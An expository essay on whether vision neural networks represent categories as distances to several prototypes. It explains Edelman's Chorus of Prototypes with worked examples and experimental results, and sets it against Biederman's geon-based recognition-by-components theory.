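# Whether trained vision models represent categories as distances to multiple prototypes

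## What does it mean to represent a category by distances to prototypes?

A vision model is a computer program, now almost always an artificial neural network, that takes in an image and produces an output such as the label "giraffe", a caption, or a numerical summary for searching a photo collection. Along the way, the network turns the image into long lists of numbers. What those lists encode about categories such as birds or furniture is an open question. One possible answer is based on the view, held by many psychologists, that people store a category as a typical case, called a prototype, and judge a new object by how much it resembles the prototype. In the 1990s, the cognitive scientist Shimon Edelman applied this idea to vision in a theory called the Chorus of Prototypes, in which the visual system describes each shape by its similarities to a set of familiar shapes. Rival theories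 describe an object by its parts and their arrangement. In Irving Biederman's version, the parts are simple volumes called geons.

Neither theory was built into the vision models in common use. These models learn their internal representations during training, so we have to test whether those representations have the form that Edelman proposed for brains. To do that, we first need to define "distance to a prototype" inside a network.

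### From an image to a point in a space

A digital image is a grid of pixels, each with brightness values. The network processes these values in layers. Each layer computes many weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum. Training sets the weights through a very large number of small corrections, each making the network slightly better at some task. The task may be labeling the photographs in ImageNet, a collection whose standard version has 1,000 categories, or one that needs no labels, such as giving similar outputs for two crops of the same picture.

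The numbers a layer produces for an image are its activations, and the full list of them is the activation vector. Its length depends on the model. AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012, has 4,096 numbers in the layer that researchers usually use. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and processes them side by side, along with an extra element called the class token, which gathers information from all of them. In *Semantic representations emerge in biologically inspired ensembles of cross-supervising neural networks* (2025), the output of a small vision transformer is the class token's activation vector after the last layer, which has 256 numbers. Every layer produces at least one activation vector for each image, so a claim about "the model's representation" is incomplete unless it specifies the layer.

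Two numbers fix a point on a map. In the same way, as Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, put it, the activations of a layer with *n* neurons fix a point in a space of *n* dimensions, with one axis for each neuron. Nobody can picture 4,096 dimensions, but the ordinary formula for distance still works. For two activation vectors **x** and **y** it is

‖**x** − **y**‖ = √[(x₁ − y₁)² + (x₂ − y₂)² + … + (xₙ − yₙ)²].

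The other common measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two vectors: (**x** · **y**) / (‖**x**‖ ‖**y**‖), where **x** · **y** is the sum of the products xᵢyᵢ. It equals 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at a right angle. The two measures can rank neighbours differently. The point (3, 4) is 5 units from (6, 8) and about 1.4 from (4, 3), so (4, 3) is closer by distance. But (6, 8) is closer by cosine similarity, with a value of 1 compared with 0.96 for (4, 3). If fog weakened every activation by half, the image's point would move halfway to the origin, but its direction would stay the same. The choice of measure depends on whether the length of the vector carries information about the object.

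A prototype here is another point in the same space. Researchers usually estimate it by averaging the activation vectors of many images of the category, and this average is called the centroid. There may be no actual image at that point, so Dreyer and colleagues display the closest training image instead. A prototype makes it possible to measure typicality. *What Makes a Good Example?* (2026) scores items for typicality in a network's own features. By this measure, dogs, cats and cows would be more typical mammals than whales or bats.

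### Prototypes, exemplars and the scale between them

For a long time philosophers treated a category as the set of things that meet a definition. Ludwig Wittgenstein objected that some categories have no such definition. Games, for example, include card games, ball games and ring-a-ring-a-roses, which overlap in many ways but have no single feature common to all. In the 1970s the psychologist Eleanor Rosch gathered evidence that membership comes in degrees. When she asked 200 American students to rate how well various items exemplified furniture, chair and sofa ranked first and telephone ranked sixtieth. People are also quicker to confirm that a robin is a bird than that a less typical species is.

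Results like these, together with earlier experiments by Michael Posner and Steven Keele, led to prototype models. *Analyzing the Benefits of Prototypes for Semi-Supervised Category Learning* (2024) defines a prototype as a summary with the same structure as a category member, with features that are frequent, average or otherwise representative. A prototype model assigns a new item to the category with the closest prototype. Exemplar models, which Douglas Medin and Marguerite Schaffer proposed in 1978 and Robert Nosofsky developed in the 1980s, store the labelled examples themselves instead of a summary. Each example influences the decision in proportion to its similarity to the new item.

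Prototype and exemplar models often make different predictions. *How do we generalize?* (2021) explains that this happens because perceived similarity falls off exponentially with physical distance, so an item's similarity to the average of several members differs from its combined similarity to those members. Suppose a category has two members, at positions 0 and 10 on a line, so that the prototype is at 5, and similarity is e raised to minus the distance. A new item at 5 has a similarity of 1 to the prototype, but its similarities to the two members add up to only 0.013. An item at 1 has a similarity of 0.018 to the prototype and a combined similarity of 0.37 to the members. The item at 5 is therefore a much better member than the item at 1 under the prototype model, but a much worse one under the exemplar model.

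*Learning from Exemplars and Prototypes in Machine Learning and Psychology* (Zubek and Kuncheva, 2018) reviews the long dispute that followed. Exemplar models can handle exceptions and capture how much a category varies. Watermelons vary in size more than basketballs do, so a sphere equally far in size from the two averages is more likely to be a watermelon. Exemplar models also fitted people's answers better in most laboratory experiments. But J. David Smith and John Paul Minda pointed out in 2000 that more than thirty of those experiments had used the same set of categories, with nine training items described by four yes-or-no features. The set is so hard to learn that in one experiment only 36 of 96 participants completed even one of 32 passes through the nine items without an error. I would not expect memorising nine awkward items to tell us much about the categories that vision models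 learn, which have a thousand natural photographs each.

Zubek and Kuncheva argue that, technically, prototype and exemplar models differ only in how many points represent a category. The nearest-mean classifier uses a single centroid per category, while the nearest-neighbour classifier keeps every training example and copies the label of the closest one. (The decision rule can differ too, since Nosofsky's model uses all the stored examples to classify an item.) Many models fall between these extremes. SUSTAIN, for example, starts with few clusters and adds a new one whenever it puts an item in the wrong category, so a simple category ends up with one or two points and a complicated one with more. Human brains may not rely on a single kind of representation either. In *Tracking prototype and exemplar representations in the brain across learning*, Bowman and colleagues found both kinds at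 the same time. For a network, then, the question is how many points per category it takes to describe the activations well.

### Two meanings of "multiple prototypes"

The phrase "multiple prototypes" has two senses, and evidence for one is easily taken as evidence for the other.

A sitting bird and a flying bird look very different, and the average of the two may resemble neither. A network that has to recognise birds may therefore do better with two prototypes, one for each pose, calling an image a bird if it lies near either. Here "multiple" means several points inside one category. *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (2025) reports an example from a single class, waterbirds. The images closest to one learned prototype showed large birds in flight, and those closest to another showed gulls standing upright. Those closest to a third showed compact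 seabirds on land or in front of bamboo, so the background had shaped that group at least as much as the bird had. ChatGPT wrote the descriptions of the groups, so they are interpretations of the pictures rather than measurements.

One point per category is sometimes enough. *To Trust Or Not To Trust Your Vision-Language Model's Prediction* (2025) uses one average per class, computed from 16 images, and performance levelled off beyond four images. With so few images, the average is stable but finer estimates are noisy. A single average is inadequate when a class splits into distinct visual groups. The paper's proposed remedy is to cluster the images of each class and keep one average per cluster.

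Suppose a system has prototypes for camels, leopards, ducks and lorries, but none for giraffes, and a giraffe's distances to the four are 3, 4, 9 and 12. If the system keeps only the nearest prototype, it classifies the giraffe as a camel and discards the other distances. If it keeps all four, it also records that the giraffe is nearly as close to a leopard and far from the other two. A llama at distances 3, 8, 9 and 12 has the same nearest prototype, but the full list distinguishes it from the giraffe. Here "multiple" means the prototypes of many categories, used together to locate one item, and the list of distances is a distance code. Edelman and Shahbazi (2012), in *Renewing the respect for similarity*, compare it to a land survey, where the distances to a few landmarks fix a point's position. Edelman, in *On what it means to see*, describes the object as "seen as" every prototype at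 once, each to its own degree.

These two senses are independent. A network could have one centre for each category and still represent every image by its distances to many centres. It could also have five centres for birds and use only the nearest one. Both senses can hold at once, as in *Visual Recognition and Categorization on the Basis of Similarities*, which relies on several representative members of each of several categories. The Chorus of Prototypes is a claim about the second sense, so finding separate clusters for sitting and flying birds does little to support it.

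### Readable, organising, used

Even in the second sense, "the model represents images by their distances to prototypes" can mean three things, from weakest to strongest. It can mean that the distances can be computed from the model's representation of an image, that they summarise that representation well, or that the model uses them. For example, a phone stores its position as latitude and longitude, from which anyone can work out its distance from Paris. But that distance may be a poor summary of where the phone's owner goes, and the phone's apps may never use it.

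Prototype distances are *readable* if one can compute them from the activations. This is trivially true for any point, even a random one, so the claim is informative only if the points represent categories and the distances give correct information about images that weren't used to choose the points. Researchers usually test this by probing, which means freezing the model's weights and fitting a simple classifier or regression to its activations. If this probe succeeds on new images, the activations contain the information in a form the probe can extract.

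In *Sparse Prototype Code Underlies Classification and Prediction Across Modalities*, Avidan, Lee and Sompolinsky (2026) classified images using frozen activations from DINOv3 7B, a large vision model trained without category labels. They computed one centroid for each of the 1,000 ImageNet categories, scaled it to length 1, and assigned each image to the category whose scaled centroid had the largest dot product with the image's activation vector. This picks the same category as cosine similarity, because the length of the image's vector scales all 1,000 scores equally. They excluded each image from the centroids they tested it against. Average accuracy was 85.5%, compared with 0.1% for guessing. Closeness to category centroids can clearly be read from this model's activations, but the researchers computed the centroids using labels the model never had, and they classified the images outside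 the network.

Prototypes are *organising* if a few of them explain the geometry of the activations better than rival accounts do. Showing this requires comparing the accounts, and high accuracy alone is not enough. Avidan and colleagues found that their centroid classifier closely tracks a trained linear readout, which classifies by weighted sums of activations with unconstrained weights, so a good score is compatible with either description. A fair test would give each account the same number of adjustable parameters, use it to predict the arrangement of images not used to fit it, and include randomly chosen reference points among the competitors. One tool for such comparisons is representational similarity analysis (RSA), which tabulates the distances between every pair of items in the network and measures how well that table agrees with one from a brain, a set of human judgements or a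 theory.

Prototype distances are *used* if the model's later computation depends on them. Images' activations in one layer may cluster around category centres as a by-product of training while later layers depend on something else, such as a single direction that happens to separate two classes. The most direct evidence comes from shifting an activation vector towards or away from a prototype, keeping everything else about it as constant as possible, running the remaining layers, and checking whether the output changes as the prototype account predicts. A shift of equal size in an unrelated direction serves as the control.

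Feature attribution also helps show which features a model uses. It divides the model's output among the regions or features of the input and gives each a relevance score for its contribution. Some versions score the neurons of an inner layer instead of the pixels. Activations record which features are present, while relevance scores estimate which of them a given prediction depended on. Dreyer and colleagues used this difference by fitting several prototypes per class to the relevance scores, so each prototype stands for a typical way of reaching a decision, such as one for flamingos photographed from a certain distance. To check such scores, researchers delete the highest-scoring features one by one and measure whether the model's confidence drops. A drop is evidence that the prediction depended on those features, but it doesn't show whether they affected it through a distance to a prototype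 or through a plain weighted sum.

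## How does Edelman's theory of multiple prototypes work?

Edelman meant the Chorus of Prototypes to explain what makes activity in the brain's visual system a representation of a particular shape, such as a cat's. He argued in 1998 that vision only needs to represent how similar shapes are to one another, so the brain doesn't have to work out an object's geometry from its image and store a description of it. Many theories of vision assumed that the brain does this. They kept a less literal version of the traditional view, which goes back to Aristotle, that a representation resembles the thing it represents.

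### Representing similarities instead of shapes

The idea came from the psychologist Roger Shepard. In 1970 he and Susan Chipman pointed out that the brain's representation of a square need not be square, but it should have more in common with the representation of a rectangle than with that of a green flash. Shepard called this kind of match second-order isomorphism. It requires the similarities among the representations to match the similarities among the objects, whereas first-order isomorphism requires each representation to resemble its own object. An arbitrary-looking list of numbers can therefore represent a giraffe, as long as it is close to the list for a camel and far from the list for a lorry.

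Shepard and Chipman asked people to judge from memory how similar 15 US states are in shape, two at a time. They then used multidimensional scaling, which places items on a map so that the distances between them fit the judged dissimilarities as well as possible. Different people's judgements gave much the same map, with states of similar outline close together, and whether people saw the outlines or only imagined them made little difference. People do much worse when they have to report the geometry of a single object, such as the slant or curvature of its surface. Edelman thought this contrast was what we should expect if the visual system keeps track of similarities and never rebuilds the shape. He also repeated Shepard and Chipman's objection that making an exact inner copy of an object only postpones the problem of recognition, because the brain would still have to recognise the copy.

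A representation can preserve similarities more or less fully. Catalogue numbers keep objects distinct but say nothing about which ones are alike. A code that preserves each object's nearest neighbour is more useful, because a new object can then inherit what is known about the closest familiar one. If a code preserves the rank order of all the distances among enough objects, one can recover their whole arrangement apart from its size, orientation and handedness. Edelman wanted this last kind. He argued that any smooth mapping from shapes to representations comes close to it within a group of similar shapes. ("Smooth" here means that small changes in shape produce small changes in the representation, without jumps or folds.)

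A smooth mapping can change the order of distances, because it can stretch some directions more than others. Suppose that animal B differs from animal A by one unit of neck length, and C differs from A by two units of leg length. If the mapping triples differences in neck length and leaves leg length alone, B ends up 3 units from A and C stays 2 units away, so C is now closer than B. This happens however small the units are. Edelman allowed for this in an appendix, where he claimed only that mappings with a limit on uneven stretching approximately preserve the order. If the greatest stretch is *q* times the smallest, the order of two distances is guaranteed to survive only when one is more than *q* times the other.

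### A module for each familiar object

An image depends on viewpoint and lighting as well as shape, so comparing images directly is a poor way to compare shapes. Two different cars seen from the front may look more alike than the same car seen from the front and from the side. Edelman's solution begins by taking many measurements of the image, as the eye does with the roughly one million fibres in each human optic nerve. These measurements define a space in which every image is a point. As an object turns, its point moves along a smooth surface, which Edelman calls the object's view space. A full turn about a single axis traces a closed loop on this surface.

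Because the surface is smooth, a few stored views are enough to estimate the rest. *A model of visual recognition and categorization* (Edelman and Duvdevani-Bar, 1997) explains that this interpolation can counter changes in pose and lighting, which allows a system to recognise a familiar object from a new angle. It doesn't help with an unfamiliar animal, for which the system has no stored views. The Chorus of Prototypes deals with unfamiliar objects by using the recognisers for familiar ones to measure how similar the new object is to each of them.

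Each recogniser, or module, is a small network for one reference object. It compares the measurements **x** of the current image with the measurements **v**₁, **v**₂, … of the stored views, and its response is

y = Σₜ wₜ exp(−‖**x** − **v**ₜ‖² / σ²).

Each term is largest when the image matches stored view *t* and falls off gradually with distance. The width σ controls how quickly it falls, and training sets the weights *w* so that the response is about the same for all the stored views. Suppose there are only two measurements, the stored views are at (0, 0) and (2, 0), and σ is 2. Weights of 0.73 then give a response of 1 at both views. Halfway between them, at (1, 0), the response is 1.14, so turning the object from one view to the other changes the response little. The point (0, 2) is as far from the first view as the second view is, but in a direction that turning the object does not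 produce, and the response there is only 0.37.

This works if changes of shape move the point in different directions from changes of viewpoint. Edelman and Duvdevani-Bar (1997), in *Visual recognition and categorization on the basis of similarities to multiple class prototypes*, tested this with simulated objects, each a cloud of ten points in space. They rotated the clouds, deformed them by moving the points at random, and compared the resulting changes in the image. Across 20,000 random combinations, the two kinds of change were nearly at right angles over a wide range of sizes. Real objects are less random than these clouds, so the result shows that the separation is possible, but not how well it holds for objects such as faces.

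A module's response therefore falls gradually as the current object's shape differs more from the reference shape, and it depends only weakly on viewpoint. The response can serve as a measure of distance, but it differs from the plain distance between two lists of measurements because training has made the module less sensitive to some differences in the measurements, such as those caused by a change in viewpoint. When several modules respond to the same object, their responses together locate it among the familiar shapes.

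The modules' joint response can be more precise than any single module's response. *Representation, Similarity, and the Chorus of Prototypes* (Edelman, 1994) bases this part of the theory on hyperacuity, people's ability to see that two lines are out of alignment by less than the spacing of the light receptors in the eye. Neurons in the visual system respond to overlapping areas, and each responds more strongly towards the centre of its area, so the relative strengths of their responses reveal a position more finely than the receptor spacing would suggest. In the same way, broadly tuned modules for a cow and a cat can distinguish many animals that are neither, because each animal produces a different balance between the two modules' responses.

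Recordings from monkeys offer some support for this design. Nikos Logothetis and colleagues trained monkeys on unfamiliar objects and recorded from the inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of the visual pathway. Many cells that responded to the trained objects preferred particular views. A few, like Edelman's modules, responded to an object from almost any angle. But Edelman could cite only three such cells in 1998, and their existence doesn't show that the brain uses them together as a set of landmarks.

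### One set of responses, several levels of category

Psychologists distinguish the basic level of categories, at which people usually name things ("dog"), from the broader superordinate level ("animal") and the narrower subordinate level ("poodle"). Edelman proposed that the same module responses can support categorization at all three levels, with a different rule for reading them at each.

To categorize an object at the basic level, it is enough to know which prototype or prototypes are closest. At the superordinate level, the set of modules that respond above some threshold helps identify the category. For example, if the modules for cat, sheep and cow respond and the others do not, the object is probably a four-legged animal. The subordinate level requires the strengths of all the responses, because two breeds of dog may activate the same modules in slightly different proportions. If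 the total activity across modules is low, the object is probably unlike anything familiar.

The responses can also yield similarity judgements. Edelman started with the cosine similarity between two objects' lists of responses, but a fixed cosine cannot reproduce two features of human judgements. People's ratings depend on what else they are comparing, and they often judge A to be more similar to B than B is to A. Edelman therefore gave each module a weight that varies with the context. To produce the asymmetry, he gave extra weight to the modules that best distinguish B, the standard of comparison, from other things. These weights let the theory accommodate Amos Tversky's evidence against treating similarity as distance. They also make the theory more flexible, so its agreement with asymmetric judgements is weak evidence for it unless something other than those judgements determines the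 weights.

### The Chorus Transform

Edelman gave the idea a general form that leaves out the modules and keeps only the distances. Let **p**₁, …, **p**ₙ be *n* prototypes and **x** an input, all of them points in a space of *d* dimensions. The Chorus Transform replaces **x** with the list of its distances to the prototypes:

CT(**x**) = c · (‖**x** − **p**₁‖, ‖**x** − **p**₂‖, …, ‖**x** − **p**ₙ‖),

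where *c* is a constant that depends only on *n*. The *d* numbers that described the input have become *n* numbers, which is a saving whenever there are fewer prototypes than dimensions.

Suppose that the prototypes are (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 3). The point (4, 3) lies at distances 5, 3 and 4 from them, so, leaving out the constant, its transform is (5, 3, 4). These three numbers are enough to recover the point. If its coordinates are *x* and *y*, the distances mean that

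x² + y² = 25, (x − 4)² + y² = 9, and x² + (y − 3)² = 16.

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 8x − 16 = 16, so x = 4. Subtracting the third from the first gives 6y − 9 = 9, so y = 3. With only the first two prototypes, the point (4, −3) would fit equally well.

Locating every point exactly in *d* dimensions requires distances to *d* + 1 prototypes in general position. The 4,096-number layer of AlexNet would need 4,097 prototypes, so the transform would not shorten the representation. Fewer distances can be enough only if the inputs occupy a small part of the space, as the views and shapes in Edelman's account do, or if an approximate location is acceptable.

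Edelman and Shahbazi also describe a coarser version that records only the order of the distances. The point (4, 3) is closest to the second prototype, then the third, then the first, so its code is (2, 3, 1). The code doesn't change if every distance doubles, or if a small error leaves the order intact. But it also gives some neighbouring points the same code, such as (5, 4) and (4, 3). One can compare two codes by their rank correlation, which is 1 when the orders agree and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

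There are *n*! possible orders of *n* prototypes, or more than 3.6 million for ten prototypes, but far fewer may occur. If the ten prototypes and all the inputs lie on a line, the order of the prototypes by distance from the input changes only at the midpoint between two prototypes. There are at most 45 such midpoints, so at most 46 different orders can occur.

### How much does Bourgain's theorem guarantee?

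Edelman and Shahbazi claim that the transform needs only a number of prototypes proportional to the logarithm of *d* to approximately preserve the distances among the original points. They base the proof on a theorem that Jean Bourgain published in 1985. If this were true for any data, a few prototypes would reliably summarize almost any layer in a network.

Bourgain's theorem guarantees that, given the distances between *N* points, we can represent each point as a list of numbers so that the distances between the lists match the original distances, up to a factor that grows no faster than log *N*. Each number in a point's list is its distance to the nearest member of some subset of the points. Later work showed that the number of subsets need only grow as the square of log *N*.

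The subsets are essential. Suppose 1,000 points are each at distance 1 from every other. If ten of them serve as prototypes, the remaining 990 all have the same transform, a list of ten equal numbers, so the transform loses every difference among them. A subset chosen by tossing a coin for each point has an even chance of separating any given pair, because the points inside it are at distance 0 from it and those outside are at distance 1. Some choice of 20 such subsets separates all 499,500 pairs. The Chorus Transform uses distances to single prototypes, which come with no such guarantee.

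The theorem also uses the logarithm of the number of points, whereas Edelman and Shahbazi refer to the number of dimensions. No small set of prototypes can preserve distances throughout a large space, so any result of this kind has to assume something about where the points lie. If a third dimension is added to the worked example, the prototypes become (0, 0, 0), (4, 0, 0) and (0, 3, 0). The points (4, 3, 5) and (4, 3, −5) are then 10 units apart, but each prototype is equally far from both.

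Even where the theorem applies, it preserves distances only approximately, and the distortion can be large. The natural logarithm of 1,000 is about 7, and the bound on distortion is some constant times that. Second-order isomorphism is supposed to preserve the rank order of similarities, but two distances of 1 and 3 could switch order within this bound.

The modules are a little closer to Bourgain's construction than the transform is, because each compares an image with a set of stored views. But those views all belong to one object, whereas Bourgain's subsets mix points from the whole collection. His theorem makes it plausible that a few well-chosen comparisons can preserve much of a layout. Only experiments can show whether the distances to ten familiar objects do so for real shapes.

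### Do people recover the arrangement of a set of shapes?

Florin Cutzu and Edelman tested second-order isomorphism with computer-generated animals. Numerical parameters controlled the shape of each animal's body, and the experimenters chose values that arranged the animals in a pattern, such as a cross, in the parameter space. Participants, who never saw the pattern, compared pairs of animals, matched an animal to one they had just seen, or recalled animals from long-term memory. Cutzu and Edelman combined response times and errors into a measure of how similar each pair seemed, then used multidimensional scaling to turn these measures into a map of the animals.

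In one of the experiments, the map from the combined data had a congruence of 0.99 with the true pattern, where 1 is a perfect match. Congruence was also high when the labels of the points were shuffled, averaging 0.86 with a standard deviation of 0.03. The difference is clearer in the mismatch that remained after Cutzu and Edelman rotated and rescaled the map to fit the true pattern, which was 0.66, compared with about 3.14 for shuffled points. People had evidently picked up the arrangement of the shapes without being told that there was one.

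A Chorus-style model did nearly as well. It had one module for each of several reference animals at the corners of the pattern, and it measured the similarity of two animals by the cosine between their two lists of module responses. Its map had a congruence of 0.98 and a mismatch of 1.11. Distances between the raw images did not recover the pattern at all, so the match depended on more than pixel similarity. The choice of reference animals must have helped, since the corners of a pattern are good places to measure it from. A fairer comparison with a person would use prototypes the model had learned before it was given the test shapes.

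Cutzu and Edelman also scrambled the animals by moving all their body parts to a common centre, which produced star-like nonsense objects. The same parameters still controlled the parts, but people recovered the pattern consistently less well. Edelman attributed this to people having no familiar prototypes for such objects, and added that familiarity should not affect a visual system that reconstructs geometry. But parts piled up at one point also hide one another, which would make the parameters harder for any system to see. Scrambling also destroys the normal arrangement of the parts, which could explain the drop under a theory based on parts and relations.

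Edelman and Shahbazi list later studies of humans and monkeys that also found a close match between real and perceived similarities. These results support second-order isomorphism more than they support prototypes, since many smooth mappings would produce the same maps. Edelman recognised this and proposed predictions that would distinguish Chorus from the other mappings.

### A system with ten prototypes

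Edelman and Duvdevani-Bar ran a larger test of the mechanism. From a commercial database of three-dimensional models, they picked ten objects at random to serve as prototypes: a cow, a cat, two human-like figures, a tuna, two cars, an F-16 fighter jet, a fly and a *Tyrannosaurus*. They showed the system one object at a time, in plain grey, centred on a white background and scaled to a standard size. A bank of 200 filters, each sensitive to light in one patch of the image, measured each image. Each object had 169 test views, covering 60 degrees in each direction from a standard view.

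The system had to recognise its own ten objects before it could use them as landmarks. With a separate threshold for each module, the average error rate was 7%. Choosing the module with the strongest response gave 10%. A second network that used all ten responses lowered the error rate to 6%.

Edelman and Duvdevani-Bar then had the system categorize 43 new objects from familiar categories, such as a goat, a shark and a pickup truck. When the system chose the category of the module with the strongest response, 45% of the answers were wrong. When it compared the whole list of ten responses with the average list for each prototype object, the error rate fell to 20%. The ten numbers were the same in both cases, so most of the improvement came from using them together. This is the study's most direct evidence for the central idea of Chorus over classification by the nearest prototype.

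It is less clear that the ten responses were better than the 200 measurements behind them. Edelman and Duvdevani-Bar tried several decision rules on both. They found that the system tended to confuse the fly with the human figures and aircraft with fish. In a separate experiment, people who judged the objects by shape alone had grouped them the same way. Edelman and Duvdevani-Bar therefore repeated the tests with new category labels, which counted the fly as a figure and put the tuna and the F-16 in one category.

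| Rule for choosing the category | Ten responses, original labels | 200 measurements, original labels | Ten responses, revised labels | 200 measurements, revised labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest average of a prototype object's views | 20% wrong | 30% | 15% | 23% |
| Vote among the nearest views used in training | 23% | 23% | 14% | 20% |
| Vote among the nearest of a larger set of stored views | 41% | 37% | 29% | 32% |

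The ten responses usually performed better, but with the original labels they did so under only one of the three rules. The revised labels are reasonable for a system that uses only shape, but they also remove its two most common mistakes, so the original labels give the more cautious estimate. Edelman and Duvdevani-Bar put the system's accuracy at about 80%, which they estimated was 10 to 15 percentage points below human accuracy.

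The compression made it harder to tell individual objects apart. Among the same 43 objects, the system confused one with another in 15% of cases using the ten responses and in 7% using the measurements. This makes sense if the modules discard details that distinguish one goat from another but don't matter for recognising goats. A visual system that has to recognise individuals must therefore keep more than the distances to a few prototypes.

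The giraffe, one of two new animals shown to the system, illustrates how the code works. On a two-dimensional map of responses from a pilot version, it correctly landed among the four-legged animals. In the full system, its responses were 1.93 for the cat, 1.87 for the cow and 1.72 for the *Tyrannosaurus*, which seem reasonable for a giraffe. But the strongest response, 3.24, came from the tuna. Edelman and Duvdevani-Bar disregarded it because the tuna responded strongly to most of the test objects and so revealed little about any of them. Their reasoning is sound, but it shows that raw closeness can mislead and that interpreting the pattern requires knowing how each prototype responds to objects in general.

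The manatee was placed less accurately, near a van on the map. Edelman blamed the coarse filters, which blur together objects with roughly the same outline. Part of the mistake came from reducing ten dimensions to two. In the full ten-dimensional list, the manatee was most similar to the tuna, then to the cow, and then to a car, which is a reasonable order for an aquatic mammal.

These tests left out many of the difficulties of vision. Edelman and Duvdevani-Bar acknowledged that the system could not handle changes in an object's position or size, or objects that partly hide one another, and that it could not describe an object's structure explicitly.

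### Objections and replies

Edelman's 1998 article appeared with some twenty commentaries. In one of the most basic objections, Ulrike Hahn and Nick Chater argued that objects have no similarities of their own for the brain to match. Any two things share endless properties, and which ones count depends on the observer. A plum and a lawnmower, for example, both weigh less than a tonne and cannot hear. Edelman (1998), in *Shape representation by Second-order Isomorphism and the Chorus model*, replied that geometry avoids this problem. However one moves, turns or rescales a plum, its shape still differs greatly from a lawnmower's and much less from a melon's. He added that his argument would still work if one compared two observers with each other instead of comparing an observer with the world.

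The reply is convincing for rigid shapes and for stimuli that an experimenter generates from known parameters. It is less convincing for photographs of birds or furniture, because no set of parameters defines their true similarities. A researcher testing second-order isomorphism in a model trained on photographs has to choose a standard of comparison, such as human judgements, and the result will depend on that choice.

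In *Appearance is more than shape, illumination, and pose*, Eklundh and Carlsson (1998) objected that Edelman had not considered how the demands of storage and recall grow. A system that knows thousands of categories must store a great many views and search them quickly. Appearance also varies for reasons other than shape, lighting and pose. Bottles, for example, have many different labels, and a system that compares whole appearances might need examples of every combination. Eklundh and Carlsson concluded that vision needs an intermediate step that extracts the shape first.

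Edelman had suggested in the article that a few hundred modules might be enough, with only a few active at any time, but tests with ten prototypes could hardly settle this. Edelman and Shahbazi later gave a better answer on the speed of recall by linking Chorus to locality-sensitive hashing, a family of methods for searching large databases. These methods compute a storage address from each item's content so that similar items tend to share an address, and a search needs to check only a few addresses. If each module's range of strong responses acts as an address, a list of the active modules will point to similar objects in memory. The parallel is good, but the usual guarantees for such methods depend on choosing the address rules at random from a suitable family, and the prototypes in Chorus come from experience. Faster lookup also doesn't solve the problem of the bottles and their labels.

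Latimer (1998), in *The Chorus scheme*, questioned whether "representation" is the right word. On his account, a representation involves three things: what it stands for, what does the standing, and someone who knows that one stands for the other. In the brain, that someone would have to be a little observer watching it. An isomorphism involves only two things whose structures match, and Latimer thought this described Chorus better. Edelman kept the word, and replied that mirroring the similarities among objects was the only approach so far that both held up in theory and worked in practice.

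The disagreement is substantive for trained networks, because a layer's activations could perfectly mirror the similarities among objects without later layers using this correspondence.

Several commentators objected that Edelman's theory treats objects as wholes. Peter Földiák pointed out that a single number doesn't specify how two things are alike. If a giraffe is coded as partly like a camel and partly like a leopard, the same code could describe a hoofed animal with spots or a predator with a hump. Robert Goldstone, who was more sympathetic, wanted to keep the whole-object code and add a second one that breaks objects into components.

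Edelman answered that his theory does not require prototypes to be whole objects. He proposed adding modules for fragments of objects, each tied to a region of the visual field. One module might respond to a camel-like head in the upper part, and another to leopard-like spots in the middle. This would resolve Földiák's ambiguity, because the positions of the fragments would show which animal contributed what. It would also bring the theory closer to its rivals, because the code would include parts and their rough arrangement. Edelman and Shahbazi went further in 2012 with a model that applies the Chorus Transform to the spatial relations between objects as well as to their shapes.

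## How does the account based on qualitative parts and relations work?

Biederman's theory, the main rival to the Chorus of Prototypes, treats recognising an object rather like recognising a spoken word. English builds its huge vocabulary from only about 44 phonemes, the basic sounds that distinguish one word from another. *Recognition-by-Components* (Biederman, 1987) proposed that vision similarly uses 36 basic shapes, called geons. Under this theory, the visual system recognises a mug by identifying a cylinder and a curved handle and working out how they fit together. The result is a structural description, which lists the object's parts and the relations between them. It records qualities such as "curved" and "beside", whereas Chorus would record distances to prototypes.

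The theory covers the first moments of recognising a single object, usually at the basic level ("dog" or "chair"). It leaves out materials such as sand and snow, which Biederman thought people recognise by texture and colour. He also suspected that recognising individual faces requires a separate mechanism.

### From edges to geons

The visual system first finds edges, the places in an image where brightness, colour or texture changes abruptly. Together, these edges form something like a line drawing. The visual system then divides this drawing into regions at deep concavities, such as the sharp inward corner where a handle meets a mug. At the same time, it detects what Biederman called non-accidental properties.

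A straight edge looks straight from almost anywhere, while a curved edge, such as the rim of a mug, looks straight only from special positions, for instance when the eye is exactly level with it. A straight line in the image is therefore strong evidence of a straight edge in the world. Biederman used five properties of this kind: straightness, smooth curvature, symmetry, parallelism, and the meeting of several edges at one point. Metric properties, such as an edge's length in the image, change almost whenever the viewer moves.

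Non-accidental properties are enough to tell geons apart. A brick usually shows a corner where three straight edges meet in a Y, while a cylinder shows two parallel sides and curved ends. More generally, a geon is the volume that a flat shape, the cross-section, sweeps out as it moves along an axis. Biederman let four things vary:

- The edges of the cross-section are straight or curved.
- The cross-section has the full symmetry of a square or circle, only the mirror symmetry of a rectangle or ellipse, or no symmetry.
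- Along the axis, the cross-section stays the same size, grows, or grows and then shrinks.
- The axis is straight or curved.

These choices give 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 36 geons. A circle that keeps its size along a straight axis makes a cylinder. If the circle grows, it makes a cone, and if the axis also bends, the shape is a horn.

Biederman kept the choices this coarse because people are bad at judging exact quantities. Deciding whether a line is 10, 12, 14, 16 or 18 centimetres long is slow and error-prone, yet people can recognise an object they see for a tenth of a second. He concluded that recognition can't depend on fine measurements. That doesn't quite follow, because the visual system might use measurements that people can't report.

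### Mugs, buckets and missing parts

The same geons can make different objects. A curved handle on the side of a cylinder makes a mug, and the same handle across the top makes a bucket. The description must therefore include the relations between geons, which Biederman also made categorical. They specify whether one geon is larger than, smaller than or about the same size as the other; whether it is above, below or beside the other; whether the two meet end to end or end to side; and whether the join is on a long or short surface of each. The mug's handle joins the long surface of the cylinder, and the bucket's handle joins the short one.

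Biederman estimated that two geons can be combined in 57.6 ways using these relations. The number is fractional because he assumed that "above", "below" and "beside" apply to only 80% of objects. With 36 × 36 choices of geons, that makes about 75,000 two-part objects, and a third geon raises the total to more than 154 million. People can readily tell apart perhaps 30,000 objects, which means learning 4.5 a day for 18 years. The calculation counts many objects twice, since a cone above a brick is also a brick below a cone, but the number of possible objects is still far larger than the number people can tell apart.

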